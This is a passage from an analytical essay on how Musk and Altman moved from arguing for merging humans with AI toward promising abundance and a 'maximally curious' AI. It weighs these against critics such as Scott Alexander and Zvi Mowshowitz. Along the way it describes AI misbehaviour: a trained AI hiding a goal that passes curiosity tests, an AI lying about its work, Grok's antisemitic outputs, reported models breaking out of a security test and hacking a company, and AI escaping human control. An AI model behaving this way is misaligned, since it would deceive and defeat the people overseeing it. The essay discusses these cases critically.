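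The fund would also spread ownership, which is closer to what Musk and Altman had wanted when they founded OpenAI. After ten years at the full rate, the original shareholders would own about 78 percent of each company, and citizens would own the other 22 percent if they had kept all their shares. That would transfer a great deal of wealth, but it is less clear that it would transfer much power, because Altman doesn't discuss votes, and 250 million small shareholders would struggle to act together against a few large ones.

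### From dividing money to dividing computing power

By 2023 Altman was considering whether to divide up the AI instead of the money. He expected the computing capacity that runs AI to become by far the most valuable commodity, since AI could do "anything". In *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, he raised the problem of whose wishes it would carry out. If rich people bought all the computing time, they could use it to become richer still. He suggested, with heavy reservations, giving each person on Earth one eight-billionth of the capacity every year. A million people who pooled their shares for what he called "a big cancer-curing run" would have one part in 8,000. In 2024 he repeated the idea as "universal basic compute", in which everybody would get a share of a future model's computing power, TechSpot reports.

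This has an advantage over a fixed sum of money. If AI became so useful that its price rose, a dividend would buy less of it, while a fixed fraction would grow with the world's supply of computers. It would also give ordinary people some influence over what AI works on. But people who needed rent money would sell their share, and wealthy buyers would end up with most of the capacity anyway. Altman's yearly renewal limits the damage, because everyone would get an equal share again the next year.

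But a share would be time on machines that somebody else runs. The operator could change the model, refuse a request or cut a user off. When Altman asked whose wishes the AI would follow, he took for granted that it would follow somebody's. Scott Alexander had complained about that assumption in 2015.

In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman (2024) put more weight on increasing the supply of AI. If people didn't build enough chips and power plants, he wrote, AI would be a scarce resource that countries fought wars over and that mostly the rich could use. With nearly limitless intelligence and plenty of energy, he thought it would eventually seem ordinary to repair the climate, found a space colony and work out the rest of physics. He wrote that superintelligence might be only "a few thousand days" away; three thousand days would run to December 2032. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could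 be just ‘a few thousand days’* (Morris, 2024) led with that forecast. Altman expected AI to affect jobs a great deal, for good and ill, though more slowly than most people thought. He pointed out that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter, and that a lamplighter would find today's prosperity unimaginable.

A year later Altman wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. He wrote on his blog that with too few computers, people might have to choose between curing cancer and giving every student a tutor, and that more computing power was "the literal key to increasing revenue" (Altman, 2025). His financial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, since a scarce technology probably would go to the rich first. But the 2021 tax would have taken shares from companies like OpenAI, while a building program would give them more to sell.

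### Two optimists who had never argued for merging

Neither Altman nor the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen needed merger to argue for abundance. Andreessen was responding to politicians' alarm about AI after the release of ChatGPT. In an interview covered by Shin (2023) in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, he said a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington.

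In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) argues that people who fear for their jobs wrongly assume there is a fixed amount of work to do. When a machine makes production cheaper, he says, prices fall and customers spend the money they save on other things, which creates new jobs making those things. Wages also rise, because workers with better tools produce more and employers compete for them. He argues that the owners of AI won't keep it to themselves, since they make the most money by selling it to all eight billion people. His most concrete forecast is that every child will have an endlessly patient AI tutor throughout childhood.

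This is a fair account of many earlier machines, but it has a problem in the last case he considers, in which AI can do everything people do. Andreessen says that prices would then fall to almost nothing and that entrepreneurs would hire people and AI for many new industries. But if an AI can do an hour of bookkeeping for 50 cents, no employer has much reason to pay a person more than that for the same work, however many new businesses open. Employers would hire people only where they cost less than AI or where customers prefer a human. Everyone else would need income from something other than work to buy even very cheap goods.

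Altman's fund would supply such an income, but Andreessen expects competition to leave most of the value with customers instead of with the companies that build AI. If he is right, the companies' shares would be worth less, and a tax on them would pay smaller dividends. People might gain mainly through low prices or mainly through ownership, but they would not get the full benefit of both.

Andreessen dismisses the idea that AI could turn against people as a "category error", arguing that AI is mathematics and code, isn't alive, and has no more goals than a toaster. But a chess program isn't alive either, and it reliably checkmates human opponents. The danger depends on whether a system acts as though it were pursuing something. The critic Alan Jacobs, in an annotated copy of Andreessen's essay, also objects that Andreessen describes AI as infinitely compassionate when it is tutoring children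 but as merely a program when someone asks if it could be harmful. Andreessen does accept one common worry, that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic took the dangers far more seriously. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he writes that the risks are the only thing standing between humanity and a fundamentally good future, then describes that future assuming people avoid the risks. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", a large population of AI systems that can do research as well as the best scientists. His main example is biology, where he estimates that more than half of all progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things.

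He thinks more intelligence would produce many more of these discoveries. The same few researchers often make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Since many discoveries don't depend on one another, AI systems could pursue them in parallel and make discoveries ten times as fast. Cells still take time to grow and trials to run, so he doubts the rate could rise a hundredfold. He therefore forecasts 50 to 100 years of biological progress within five to ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, which he thinks might come as early as 2026. He mentions uploading minds, the most extreme kind of merger, only to say that it probably won't happen in that period.

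Amodei is less confident about distributing cures than about inventing them. Economic output per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and he isn't sure that AI can close the gap. He also sees no strong reason to think AI will favor democracy or peace.

He also disagrees with Andreessen about work. He thinks people will benefit from AI for a while, because if it can do 90 percent of a job, someone who concentrates on the remaining 10 percent could get up to ten times as much done. In the long run, he expects AI to become so capable and cheap that this no longer holds. A universal basic income would then be only a small part of the answer. He also raises, with many doubts, the possibility of an economy of AI systems that give people resources based on what the systems judge to be worth rewarding.

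### Sharing the gains is different from keeping control

The four arguments for merging were about rivalry between people and AI, control of AI, keeping up with it, and spreading the power it brings. The promise of abundance best answers the fear of not keeping up. It includes an income for people who lose their jobs, and Amodei has a sensible reply to those who would feel useless. He writes that most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and that it doesn't seem to bother them much. He might spend a day trying to get faster at cycling up a mountain, even though others are much faster. Altman makes a related point, that people care about what other people do and don't care very much about machines.

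These replies are convincing about hobbies and friendships but less so about politics. A cyclist who loses every race can still vote, but people who are far less capable than AI might lose their say in political decisions. That lack of control was presumably part of what bothered Musk about living like a house cat.

Sharing the gains is about who receives the money and goods that AI produces, while keeping control is about who can direct or stop it. A society could manage either one without the other. For example, a handful of executives might have perfect control of a superintelligence and share nothing, or an AI that nobody could switch off might give everyone a good house.

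Altman's dividend depends on people controlling AI. Each citizen would get $13,600 from a fund, which has the money because the government can tax companies, and those companies are valuable because their AI does what they tell it to. If the AI stops obeying them, their shares are a claim on something the companies no longer control. The same is true of a share of computing time. Distributing the gains widely therefore depends on control and can't replace it. At most, it could stop one person or company from having all the control while AI still obeys people.

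In *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, Ilya Sutskever agreed that a superintelligence could stop serving people and pursue some other purpose, though he said he didn't want it to. He compared a powerful AI to an 18-year-old leaving for college, whose upbringing might contain a misunderstanding that grows over time. The AI might also understand its instructions perfectly and dislike them. "They want me to be a doctor," he imagined it thinking. "I really want to be a YouTuber." Its behavior might also change as it grew stronger.

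Neither Altman's tax nor Andreessen's market deals with such an AI. Amodei's speculative economy, in which AI systems decide what to reward, depends even more on their goodwill. He says their judgment should ultimately derive from human values, but if it drifted from those values, people might be very rich and have no way to object.

### Can alignment and regulation do the rest?

Supporters of abundance can answer that an essay about wealth doesn't have to solve every other problem. Alignment research and regulation, which both Altman and Amodei support, can take care of control. This division of labor is reasonable, since nobody expects an economist who proposes a tax on power companies to explain how to prevent a reactor meltdown. In "The Gentle Singularity," Altman also explicitly puts solving alignment ahead of making superintelligence cheap and widely available.

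The answer limits the abundance argument to describing what people will get if alignment succeeds, without giving any reason to expect that it will. Merger had been appealing because its advocates thought it might get around the alignment problem. In 2023, Sutskever called alignment the most difficult of the technical challenges ahead and conceded that researchers did not know how to make an AI pursue chosen values unerringly.

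Regulation was at a similarly early stage. In the same profile, Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, suggested a special license for any cluster of chips large enough to train a leading model, and compulsory reports whenever an AI did something unusual. Sutskever wanted teams of smaller AI systems to watch the largest ones permanently. Altman asked the US Senate for regulation, but complained of overregulation when a proposed European law would have classed GPT-4 as high-risk. Reporters thought he was threatening to leave Europe, but he told The Atlantic he had only said that OpenAI wouldn't operate there illegally if it couldn't comply. Someone can consistently want a global watchdog for superintelligence and dislike a particular European bill, but a company's general support for regulation doesn't show which rules it will accept against its own interests.

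Andreessen can't use this answer, because he rejects both parts of it. He thinks regulation would protect a cartel of large AI companies from start-ups and that alignment has become a way to police speech. In Andreessen and Casado (2023), *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, a discussion published by his own firm, he argues for leaving the future of AI to the free market. He is right to ask whose values an aligned AI would have, which is similar to Altman's question about computing time. But his argument that AI is safe depends on his claim that it cannot have goals, and competition among companies would not correct an AI that did have them.

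Promises of abundance can also make people less patient with safety work. If AI could cure most diseases, every year of delay would mean more deaths, and Andreessen calls developing it "a moral obligation". Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to build powerful AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that join. He has serious reasons, above all the fear of dictatorships with better AI. But hurrying would leave researchers less time to learn how to control what the coalition was building.

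### Who was sharing in the gains by 2026?

Access to AI has spread about as widely as Andreessen predicted. ChatGPT had more than 300 million weekly users at the start of 2025, and OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) puts its users at 1 billion that August. Prices also fell steeply. In "Three Observations" (February 2025), Altman wrote that the cost of a given level of AI drops about tenfold every year. His example was a faster drop, of about 150-fold in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024.

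But use is weak evidence about income. A bookkeeper whose employer replaced her with a paid version of ChatGPT still counts as a user if she uses the free version at home. Better evidence would be whether wages had risen with output, and whether more households owned part of the companies that profited.

The many proposals on ownership gave few details. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund, and a four-day week* (2026) reports that OpenAI issued a 13-page policy paper in April 2026 calling for dividends to citizens and safety nets that start automatically. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) adds that the company wanted to build electricity grids faster. The proposed public wealth fund would give every citizen a stake in growth driven by AI, but according to Futurism, OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies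 to work out how to finance it. Futurism also objected that the plan would tie the public's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts. Altman's 2021 essay was more specific, naming a tax rate, a tax base and a sum.

Others wanted to go further. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that every major AI lab put half of its stock into a national fund, and Altman discussed giving up a stake in OpenAI. Stanford's *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches* criticizes such plans for leaving the shares with the government and never explaining how citizens would receive any money. OpenAI described its ideas in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) as "early and exploratory" and offered research grants of up to $100,000 to people to develop them. By August it had chosen 14 projects.

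Altman had meanwhile become less sure that the gains from technology would spread on their own. In "Three Observations" he wrote that greater equality "does not seem technologically determined" and that the balance of power between capital and labor "could easily get messed up". He still hoped that lowering the price of AI might be enough, but was open to giving everyone a computing budget. He also expected land and luxury goods to become much more expensive while most other things got cheaper, leaving people to compete hardest for the things that mark status.

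In 2021 Altman looked forward to software that would do "almost everything". A larger change came in June 2026, when he and Jakub Pachocki wrote in OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people should keep deciding what is worth doing. They still promised prosperity, along with a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. The April paper had likewise covered both dividends and plans for containing rogue AI. To Vima reports that Altman explained that paper to Axios by citing job losses, social unrest and machines that humans cannot control.

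Amodei said in 2024 that he would probably keep talking mostly about risks, and he did so in a 38-page sequel published in January 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his warning that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and may lack the maturity to use it. It also reports that AI was by then doing 90 percent of the programming for Anthropic's products, including the company's own AI.

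## Why did Musk start an AI company when he already had Neuralink?

By early 2023 Musk had spent more than six years on brain implants, partly because he wanted to tie AI systems to the wills of individual people, but Neuralink had not yet operated on anyone. That spring he founded xAI to build the kind of system that implants were supposed to make safe, and he had a new argument for why such a system would let people live.

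### The decision in March 2023

Musk started an AI company partly out of resentment of OpenAI, according to Isaacson. He had helped found and fund OpenAI, and in 2018 its leaders had refused to fold it into Tesla. In February 2023 he summoned Altman to Twitter, which he now owned, and asked him to bring OpenAI's founding documents. He wanted to know how a non-profit funded by donations could legally become a business that might make millions. Musk declined Altman's offer of shares and then began attacking the company repeatedly. Altman called him "a jerk" in an interview but thought he really cared about what would happen to humanity.

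In March OpenAI released GPT-4, and Google followed with a rival chatbot. Musk worried that Microsoft and Google would train politically slanted systems, that an AI able to teach itself might turn hostile, and that thousands of chatbots could flood Twitter with disinformation and scams. He asked Isaacson to come to Austin, where they sat with Shivon Zilis, a Neuralink executive and the mother of two of Musk's children, at her home. "What can be done to make AI safe?" Musk asked. He said human intelligence was leveling off because people had too few children, while computer intelligence was growing exponentially. His two answers were to get his rockets to Mars sooner and to start an AI company. In Isaacson's account, he didn't bring up implants.

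An implant connects a person to an AI, but somebody has to train that AI. In 2023 the trainer would most likely have been OpenAI or Google, and Musk trusted neither. He didn't give this as a reason, but it helps explain why Neuralink wasn't enough for him. He also had unusual training data, including more than a trillion Twitter posts and 160 billion frames of video a day from Tesla's cars. Isaacson writes that Musk eventually tied xAI, Neuralink and his other AI projects together in pursuit of AGI, so the new company supplemented Neuralink rather than replacing it.

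The same month, Musk signed an open letter that called for a six-month pause in developing systems more advanced than GPT-4. Fortune (2023) reports that more than 1,000 people signed, and quotes the letter's statement that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Musk was about to become one of those leaders. A pause would have suited him, since xAI had no model yet and could have used the six months to catch up.

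That is a reason for suspicion, but someone who wants a pause and doesn't expect to get one can consistently sign the letter and start building. At xAI's launch, Musk said that he would pause AI if he could but that a pause didn't seem realistic, and that he had been reluctant to enter the field because the power of a superintelligence worried him. But each new competitor makes a pause less realistic, because there is one more company to persuade.

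### The curiosity argument

In April Musk gave his new team three goals: a program that could write computer code, a politically neutral chatbot, and an AGI that would reason and pursue truth. He announced the third publicly on 14 July 2023, in a live audio discussion on Twitter with xAI's founding team. He said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*). Such an AI would try to understand the universe, he said, and would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity". He thought people were probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system.

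Musk preferred building a curious AI to teaching one right from wrong. He objected that someone would have to decide whose morality to teach, and that a system trained to be good also learns what the opposite looks like and might flip. "If you program Luigi, you inherently get Waluigi," he said, referring to the video-game hero and his villainous double. Three days after the launch discussion, Scott Alexander replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He sympathized with the worry about whose morality to use but found little evidence of flipping. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against praising Hitler, and in his experience it kept refusing even after he had asked it to praise a string of other historical figures. He also argued that if flipping were a real danger, a curious AI could flip too, and come to prefer moon dust to cities.

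Musk's argument works only if developers can give an AI this goal and the AI keeps it as it becomes more capable. The AI must also find people more interesting than anything else it could make from the same matter and energy, a much harder condition to meet than finding them more interesting than Mars. Finally, that interest must lead it to keep people alive, numerous and free.

### What would a curious AI do with people?

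Alexander points out that scientists are very curious about fruit flies, and that their curiosity usually harms the flies. An AI that wanted to understand people might let half of them flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might study happy people until it had learned what it could, then move on, as researchers have done with colonies of contented rats. Or it might dissect a few thousand people and simulate the rest, because simulations take fewer resources and are easier to vary.

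A curious AI might also need very few people. A poll of 1,000 people measures a percentage to within about three points, and a poll of a million to within about a tenth of a point, almost regardless of the country's population. An AI interested in how humans usually behave could therefore learn nearly as much from a million people as from eight billion. A larger population would be more useful if the AI cared more about rare events, such as great inventions or unusual lives. Even then, curiosity alone would not make it want to preserve everyone now alive.

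The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the remaining possibility, that something else might be more interesting than people, when he and the businessman John Collison interviewed Musk in February 2026. Patel asked whether humans were really the most interesting collection of atoms. "But we're more interesting than rocks," Musk replied, according to the podcast's transcript. Patel said the proper comparison was with what an AI could turn people into. Musk then gave a better answer, arguing that eliminating humanity would free enough material for only a tiny increase in the number of robots, all much like one another, and that the AI would lose everything it could have learned from watching people develop.

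This is the strongest part of Musk's case because people don't have to be the most interesting thing in the universe, only worth the few resources needed to keep them. But it depends on the robots being alike. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) asks why an AI that valued variety wouldn't make its robots different from one another. He also notes that Musk moves between several goals for the AI. An AI that wanted to observe interesting things might keep people around, but one that wanted to understand where humanity was going could do so most easily if humanity stopped developing.

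Patel also argued by analogy that humans want to understand the universe but aren't helping chimpanzees spread. Musk answered that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but had set up protected zones for them instead. He had made the opposite point in 2018, when he told Axios that humans had pushed other primates into small corners of the Earth, which include those protected zones.

### Could xAI build it?

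Even if a truly curious AI would be safe, Alexander considers making one the more serious problem. Developers shape an AI's behavior mostly by rewarding some actions and penalizing others. Many different goals can produce the same rewarded actions, and nobody can yet tell which one the AI has learned. An AI that explored jungles and sent probes to distant moons would pass every test of curiosity, but its actual goal might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty.

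An AI trained to be curious might instead learn to seek complexity. By one common definition, something is complex if no shorter description can reproduce it, which makes random noise more complex than anything alive. English text carries about one bit of information per character, while a randomly chosen letter carries 4.7, so a page of gibberish is more complex than a page of Shakespeare. An AI that had learned this version of curiosity might behave well throughout training and later aim to replace people with random noise.

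Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Musk could order such an AI to be maximally curious and tell it to stop if it began cutting people open. If he built it to be curious from the start, he could never reverse the decision. This is a good argument for keeping the choice open, but Musk doesn't think anyone will be able to give orders to a superintelligence for long.

A separate difficulty with truth-seeking is that someone can seek the truth and still serve terrible aims. *maximal curiousity is not useful*, a post on LessWrong, observes that people mostly want the truth because it helps them predict things and so get what they want. Those wants may be good or bad. Patel's example was the physicists who worked for the Nazis and the Soviets. They were good at finding the truth about physics, but he wouldn't have wanted them to become more and more powerful. Musk said that people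 stuck in such a system will do their physics inside it. That may be fair to the physicists, but he was conceding Patel's point.

Musk also argued that an AI can't fool physics, because a badly designed rocket blows up. Patel replied that an AI could be right about the rocket and still lie to people about what it had done. When asked how xAI would prevent this, Musk described "debuggers", tools that would trace a mistake or deception to its origin inside the model, and praised Anthropic's work on them. The plan is sensible, but it is ordinary alignment research, and curiosity doesn't make it easier. Musk conceded that he was dealing in probabilities and said trying was better than not trying.

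xAI's own record gives little reason for confidence. On 8 July 2025 its chatbot Grok attacked Jews on Musk's social network and repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler". Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reports that xAI deleted most of the worst posts and said it would block hate speech before Grok posted it. A chatbot's outburst can't settle how a superintelligence would behave. But xAI wanted a truth-seeking model and got this one, and its first remedy was a filter on the output.

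Mowshowitz writes that the people who used to make up xAI's safety team had left by February 2026. Musk responded that safety teams are powerless and exist to reassure outsiders, and that safety was everyone's job at xAI. Mowshowitz is a severe critic of Musk, and a company can do safety research without a safety department. But a plan that depends on finding deception inside a model needs specialists in that work.

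### How the argument differs from merger

In 2016, Musk argued for implants on the grounds that an AI would not act independently if it was part of a person. In the curiosity argument, the AI does act independently, but its interest in people is supposed to give it a reason to keep them around. People don't have to be fast or clever to be interesting, so they would not need to keep up with the AI, and the slow connection between brains and computers would no longer matter. Safety would depend on the AI's own goals, which in the merger argument the human was supposed to supply.

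People would therefore end up roughly where Musk had once feared they would. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (July 2026), the magazine's editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, reminded him of his warning that humans would at best be the AI's pet Labradors. He replied, "Well, Labradors are pretty happy creatures." He had always thought of the pet's life as one of the better outcomes. The implant was supposed to offer people more than a pet's life, but an AI's curiosity doesn't offer them that.

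Musk still saw a use for implants. According to a summary of his talk at a Y Combinator event in June 2025, he said that superintelligence didn't require Neuralink and would come before many people had an implant, but that implants would let people exchange far more information with machines and might extend their senses and intelligence. This fits the modest, long-term aim he had described in 2024. It also means that his case for people getting through the arrival of superintelligence depends on the curiosity argument alone.

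Musk's forecasts left less and less time for Neuralink, the slower plan. In July 2023 he predicted superintelligence within five or six years, meaning an AI "smarter than any human, at anything", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk says ‘digital superintelligence’ could exist in 5–6 years*. He added that being smarter than all humans combined was a higher bar. By June 2025 he was saying that superintelligence would certainly come that year or the next. In 2026 he expected AI to be smarter than all humans combined in about five years.

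He also began to make an argument that counts directly against merger. In February 2026 he told Patel that companies made up entirely of AI and robots would far outperform any with people in the loop, just as a spreadsheet would get worse if humans calculated some of its cells. A person joined to an AI by an implant seems to have the same problem, since a faster link would not make the brain itself faster.

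### Taking part

Musk's reason for building AI has changed less than his reasons for thinking it safe. At the company's 2023 launch he said that spectators don't get to decide the outcome. In 2025 he said he had held back from AI and robots for fear of making something like the Terminator, then concluded that they were coming whether or not he joined in. When he introduced a new version of Grok that July, a day after the "MechaHitler" posts, he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, and would at least like to be alive to see it.

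A year later, he told The Economist, "You can't beat them, join them," to explain why he had started an AI company. In 2019 he had used nearly the same proverb to recommend merging with machines that people could not outsmart.

The argument for taking part depends on the participant's effect on the outcome, and Musk's own account weakens it. In the same interview he said that he had helped to create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, that Anthropic had then split off from OpenAI, and that his actions had "really accelerated AI", which he hadn't intended. He concluded that all roads lead to acceleration, but one could also conclude that founding AI companies is a poor way to make AI safer. A curious Grok would also protect people only if it became the most powerful AI or could restrain the others. Musk expects about ten very powerful systems around the world, and most of their makers haven't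 adopted his plan.

By then his view of a pause had changed too. In 2023 he would have pressed a stop button. In 2026 he told The Economist that he couldn't see a way to stop AI, and that even if a stop button existed, perhaps nobody should press it, because the most likely result of AI was plenty for everyone. He described himself as merely one of about 500 people who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Minton Beddoes asked whether he still put the chance of killer robots ending humanity at 10 to 20 percent, as he had the year before. He said the risk was not zero, then talked about the eventual heat death of the universe and described his philosophy as "Let's enjoy the ride."

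Musk said "enjoy the ride" on AI in an interview recorded the day before OpenAI disclosed that some of its most advanced models had broken out of a security test and hacked another company, according to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026). But he was not completely resigned to AI's course. In September, when Amodei warned that people could lose control of AI and called for slower development, Musk posted his support, according to Beijing Daily's *人类可能会失去对人工智能的控制？* (2026).

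That summer, Musk proposed that leading AI companies, possibly including Chinese ones, talk every week or two and give their rivals a week or two to test each new frontier model before its release. If the rivals found a serious danger and the developer did nothing, they would alert the government, which could limit the release. He thought competitors would understand the models better than officials and would be eager to point out one another's faults. They would be eager to do that, but they might also find it convenient to overlook a fault they all shared. The plan could catch a dangerous model while people can still withhold it, an ability Musk doesn't expect them to have forever.

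### Plenty without control

Musk told Patel that he didn't expect people to control anything "vastly more intelligent" than they are. If there is a million times as much machine intelligence as human intelligence, he said, it would be foolish to assume people can keep control of it. He said they can only try to give it good values. He told The Economist that humans would probably no longer be in charge by 2036.

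Mowshowitz credits Musk for saying so openly but objects that he is building AI anyway. He also quotes Rob Bensinger, who co-wrote *The Problem*. Bensinger answers that people can still press their governments for an international ban on superintelligence, so they do not yet have to rely on an AI finding them worth keeping. Musk would presumably reply that no such ban is coming. He has believed for a decade that nobody can stop AI, and he has been helping to build it for much of that time.

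Musk may not think humans will lose control entirely, if he counts people who have merged with AI among those in charge. In 2016 he imagined a world with nothing to fear from AI "because we are the AI, collectively". But he didn't offer merging as a way for people to keep control in either of the 2026 interviews, even when the interviewers pressed him on who would be in charge.

He offered them abundance. He told The Economist to expect "an age of amazing abundance, where anyone can have anything they can think of", and predicted that money wouldn't matter in 2036. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, had told investors to expect most of its revenue from AI. When his interviewer pointed out that people had bought shares in his companies hoping to make money, Musk granted that they would need it until 2036.

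The abundance Musk predicts depends mainly on robots. In an interview with Isaacson that aired in October 2026, he estimated that digital superintelligence alone would raise the world's output by 20 to 30 percent, according to Kuai Keji's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026). That is far from giving everyone anything they can think of. To get there, he is counting on humanoid robots that build more robots, and on solar power in space. He told Patel that using a millionth of the sun's energy would mean an economy roughly 100,000 times the size of today's. He also had a nearer use in mind, which was closing the US deficit. *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit* (Allen, 2026) reports that after his time cutting federal spending, he saw no way to close it from within the government.

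Altman's plan for sharing the gains assumes that companies control their AI and that governments can tax the companies. Musk expects neither condition to last. When The Economist asked whether he would sell his robots or keep them and sell what they made, he said it would be vanity to think he would control an AI vastly smarter than himself. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li milyarder Musk, gelecekte yapay zekanın kendi kendini kontrol edeceğini söyledi*, he said in the interview with Isaacson that not even the so-called rich would control AI and that it would control itself.

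## Was merger dropped, renamed or left unsaid?

Musk never stopped talking about merging with AI, but it is less clear why Altman talked about it less. He may have stopped believing that people needed to merge with AI. He may have decided that they were already doing so whenever they used ChatGPT, which would fit his 2017 essay. Or he may have believed in merger all along and kept quiet because he now had investors, customers and lawmakers to consider.

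Each possibility should leave different evidence. If Altman changed his mind, he should describe the danger differently and prefer other remedies, to friends as well as strangers. If he thinks chatbots are the merger, he should say so when he writes about them, and they should do some of what he once expected a merger to do. If he was keeping quiet, he should have been most guarded with people who could hurt his company, and more open once they had less power over it. A private message or a colleague's account from those years would be better evidence, but none seems to have surfaced.

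### The word comes back in 2025

In June 2025 Altman wrote in "The Gentle Singularity", a post on his blog, that "the singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly". He didn't explain what he meant by the merge. He may have meant implants, since just before that sentence he imagined brain-computer interfaces and people who decide to "plug in". But he also wrote that hundreds of millions of people rely on ChatGPT every day, so he may have meant that reliance.

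He did not need to rename the merge, because in 2017 he already counted phones and search engines as its start. He called it gradual and warned that gradual processes are hard to notice. A chatbot that people consult every day fits that description better than anything he could have cited then.

Altman's writing about the merge had changed a great deal by 2025. In 2017 he expected it to "get a lot weirder", wanted the whole world to coordinate on it, and warned that without a successful merge humanity might "fade into an evolutionary tree branch". In 2025 he found the approach of superintelligence "much less weird than it seems like it should be", and thought that living through it would feel "impressive but manageable". He expected that many people would go on living much as before and that at least some would probably plug in, and he mentioned no penalty for those who didn't. If most people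 can safely decline to merge, humanity doesn't need the merge to survive.

Altman's treatment of social media changed too. In 2017 he cited social media feeds as part of his evidence that the merge had begun. He predicted in a footnote that "attention hacking" would be his generation's sugar epidemic, but he still called a merge probably the best case. In 2025 the feeds were his example of misaligned AI. He wrote that they understand what people want in the next minute and exploit it at the expense of what people want in the long run. Few machines are more closely involved in people's lives, yet by his account the feeds work against their users. He now wanted to solve alignment first, and he didn't suggest that bringing people and machines closer would help.

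### Does relying on a chatbot do what merger was for?

How much people rely on ChatGPT depends partly on their age. In *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*, an interview with the large Silicon Valley investment firm Sequoia Capital, Altman says college students use it as an operating system with complex workflows, people in their twenties and thirties use it as a life adviser, and older people mostly use it for search. Most of what the older users do with ChatGPT is something Altman would already have called merging in 2017.

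Torres thinks that the students really have begun to merge with AI, because they have made it part of how they think and might experience its sudden loss as a "serious if reversible form of brain damage". Considering what a person could still do without AI is a better test of merger than counting users, but it measures dependence. Someone who needs insulin would be worse off without it than any student without ChatGPT, and nobody would say that person had merged with the manufacturer.

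Torres's evidence about students is also weaker than it looks. At the end of 2025, Torres asked a class of 350 whether they knew of a classmate who had used a chatbot to generate an entire assignment, and two-thirds raised their hands. They could all have been thinking of the same few students.

Chatbots best address Musk's worry about keeping up with AI, if keeping up means getting things done. They could help people do much more without surgery. In "Three Observations", from February 2025, Altman wrote that within a decade perhaps everyone on Earth would be able to accomplish more than the most impactful person can today.

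In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to start his own company, Safe Superintelligence, told Patel that he saw a problem with this future even if every AI did exactly as its owner wished. Each person would have an AI that earned money for them, argued for their interests in politics and occasionally sent a short report. The person would read it and reply, "Great, keep it up." Sutskever said that such a person is "no longer a participant", which he thought was a precarious position.

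He offered a solution, though he said twice that he didn't like it: people could become "part-AI with some kind of Neuralink++". A person would then understand whatever the AI understood, and so would be fully involved in whatever it was doing. The doubts about bandwidth also apply here, since a brain may be no better at taking in understanding all at once than at absorbing a book in a millisecond. He suggested the implant because he thought a loyal assistant would leave people without this involvement, which is close to what Musk had wanted from a third layer of the mind.

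A chatbot does even less to keep people in control of AI. People who can't work without a system are slower to switch it off, and the company that runs it gains power over them. Altman warned in "The Gentle Singularity" that a small misalignment, multiplied by hundreds of millions of users, could do great harm. That harm can fall on the people closest to a chatbot. Truthdig reports that in spring 2026 OpenAI faced eight wrongful-death lawsuits alleging that people killed themselves or others after ChatGPT encouraged them. These cases concern a tiny share of users, but a user can feel close to a chatbot that doesn't care about them, and that kind of closeness wouldn't make the two the single team that Altman wanted.

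So everyday use of AI may count as merger under Altman's loose definition without protecting anyone in the way he hoped. He doesn't seem to think it offers that protection either. He writes in "The Gentle Singularity" that people don't care very much about machines, which would be an odd remark if he still expected friendship with chatbots to prevent a war between species.

### What reasons did Altman have to keep quiet?

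Altman had already suggested in "The Merge" that people stop naming this subject as it gets closer. He wrote that people used to call it the singularity, but that it now felt "uncomfortable and real enough that many seem to avoid naming it at all". By 2023 he had more practical reasons than discomfort to be discreet.

One reason to talk less about merger was money. In January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI's founders had no idea at the start that they would have to build a product company or would need "such a crazy amount of capital". Microsoft first invested in 2019. When it put in far more in January 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that Altman and his team would effectively have to hand over control of OpenAI until it had earned enough to repay the investment and more. Fortune described this as "lending the company to Microsoft". Microsoft sells software to offices, and an essay that presents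 AI as a rival species and suggests electrodes in the brain would not have helped those sales.

The public and lawmakers also mattered more. Most of ChatGPT's users had presumably never read Altman's blog, and he hoped to influence the regulation he was asking the US Senate for. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* lists laws that OpenAI has since lobbied against or tried to weaken, including California's proposed safety standards for frontier AI companies and the European Union's AI Act. A company trying to influence legislation doesn't want legislators quoting its chief executive's thoughts about uploading brains to the cloud.

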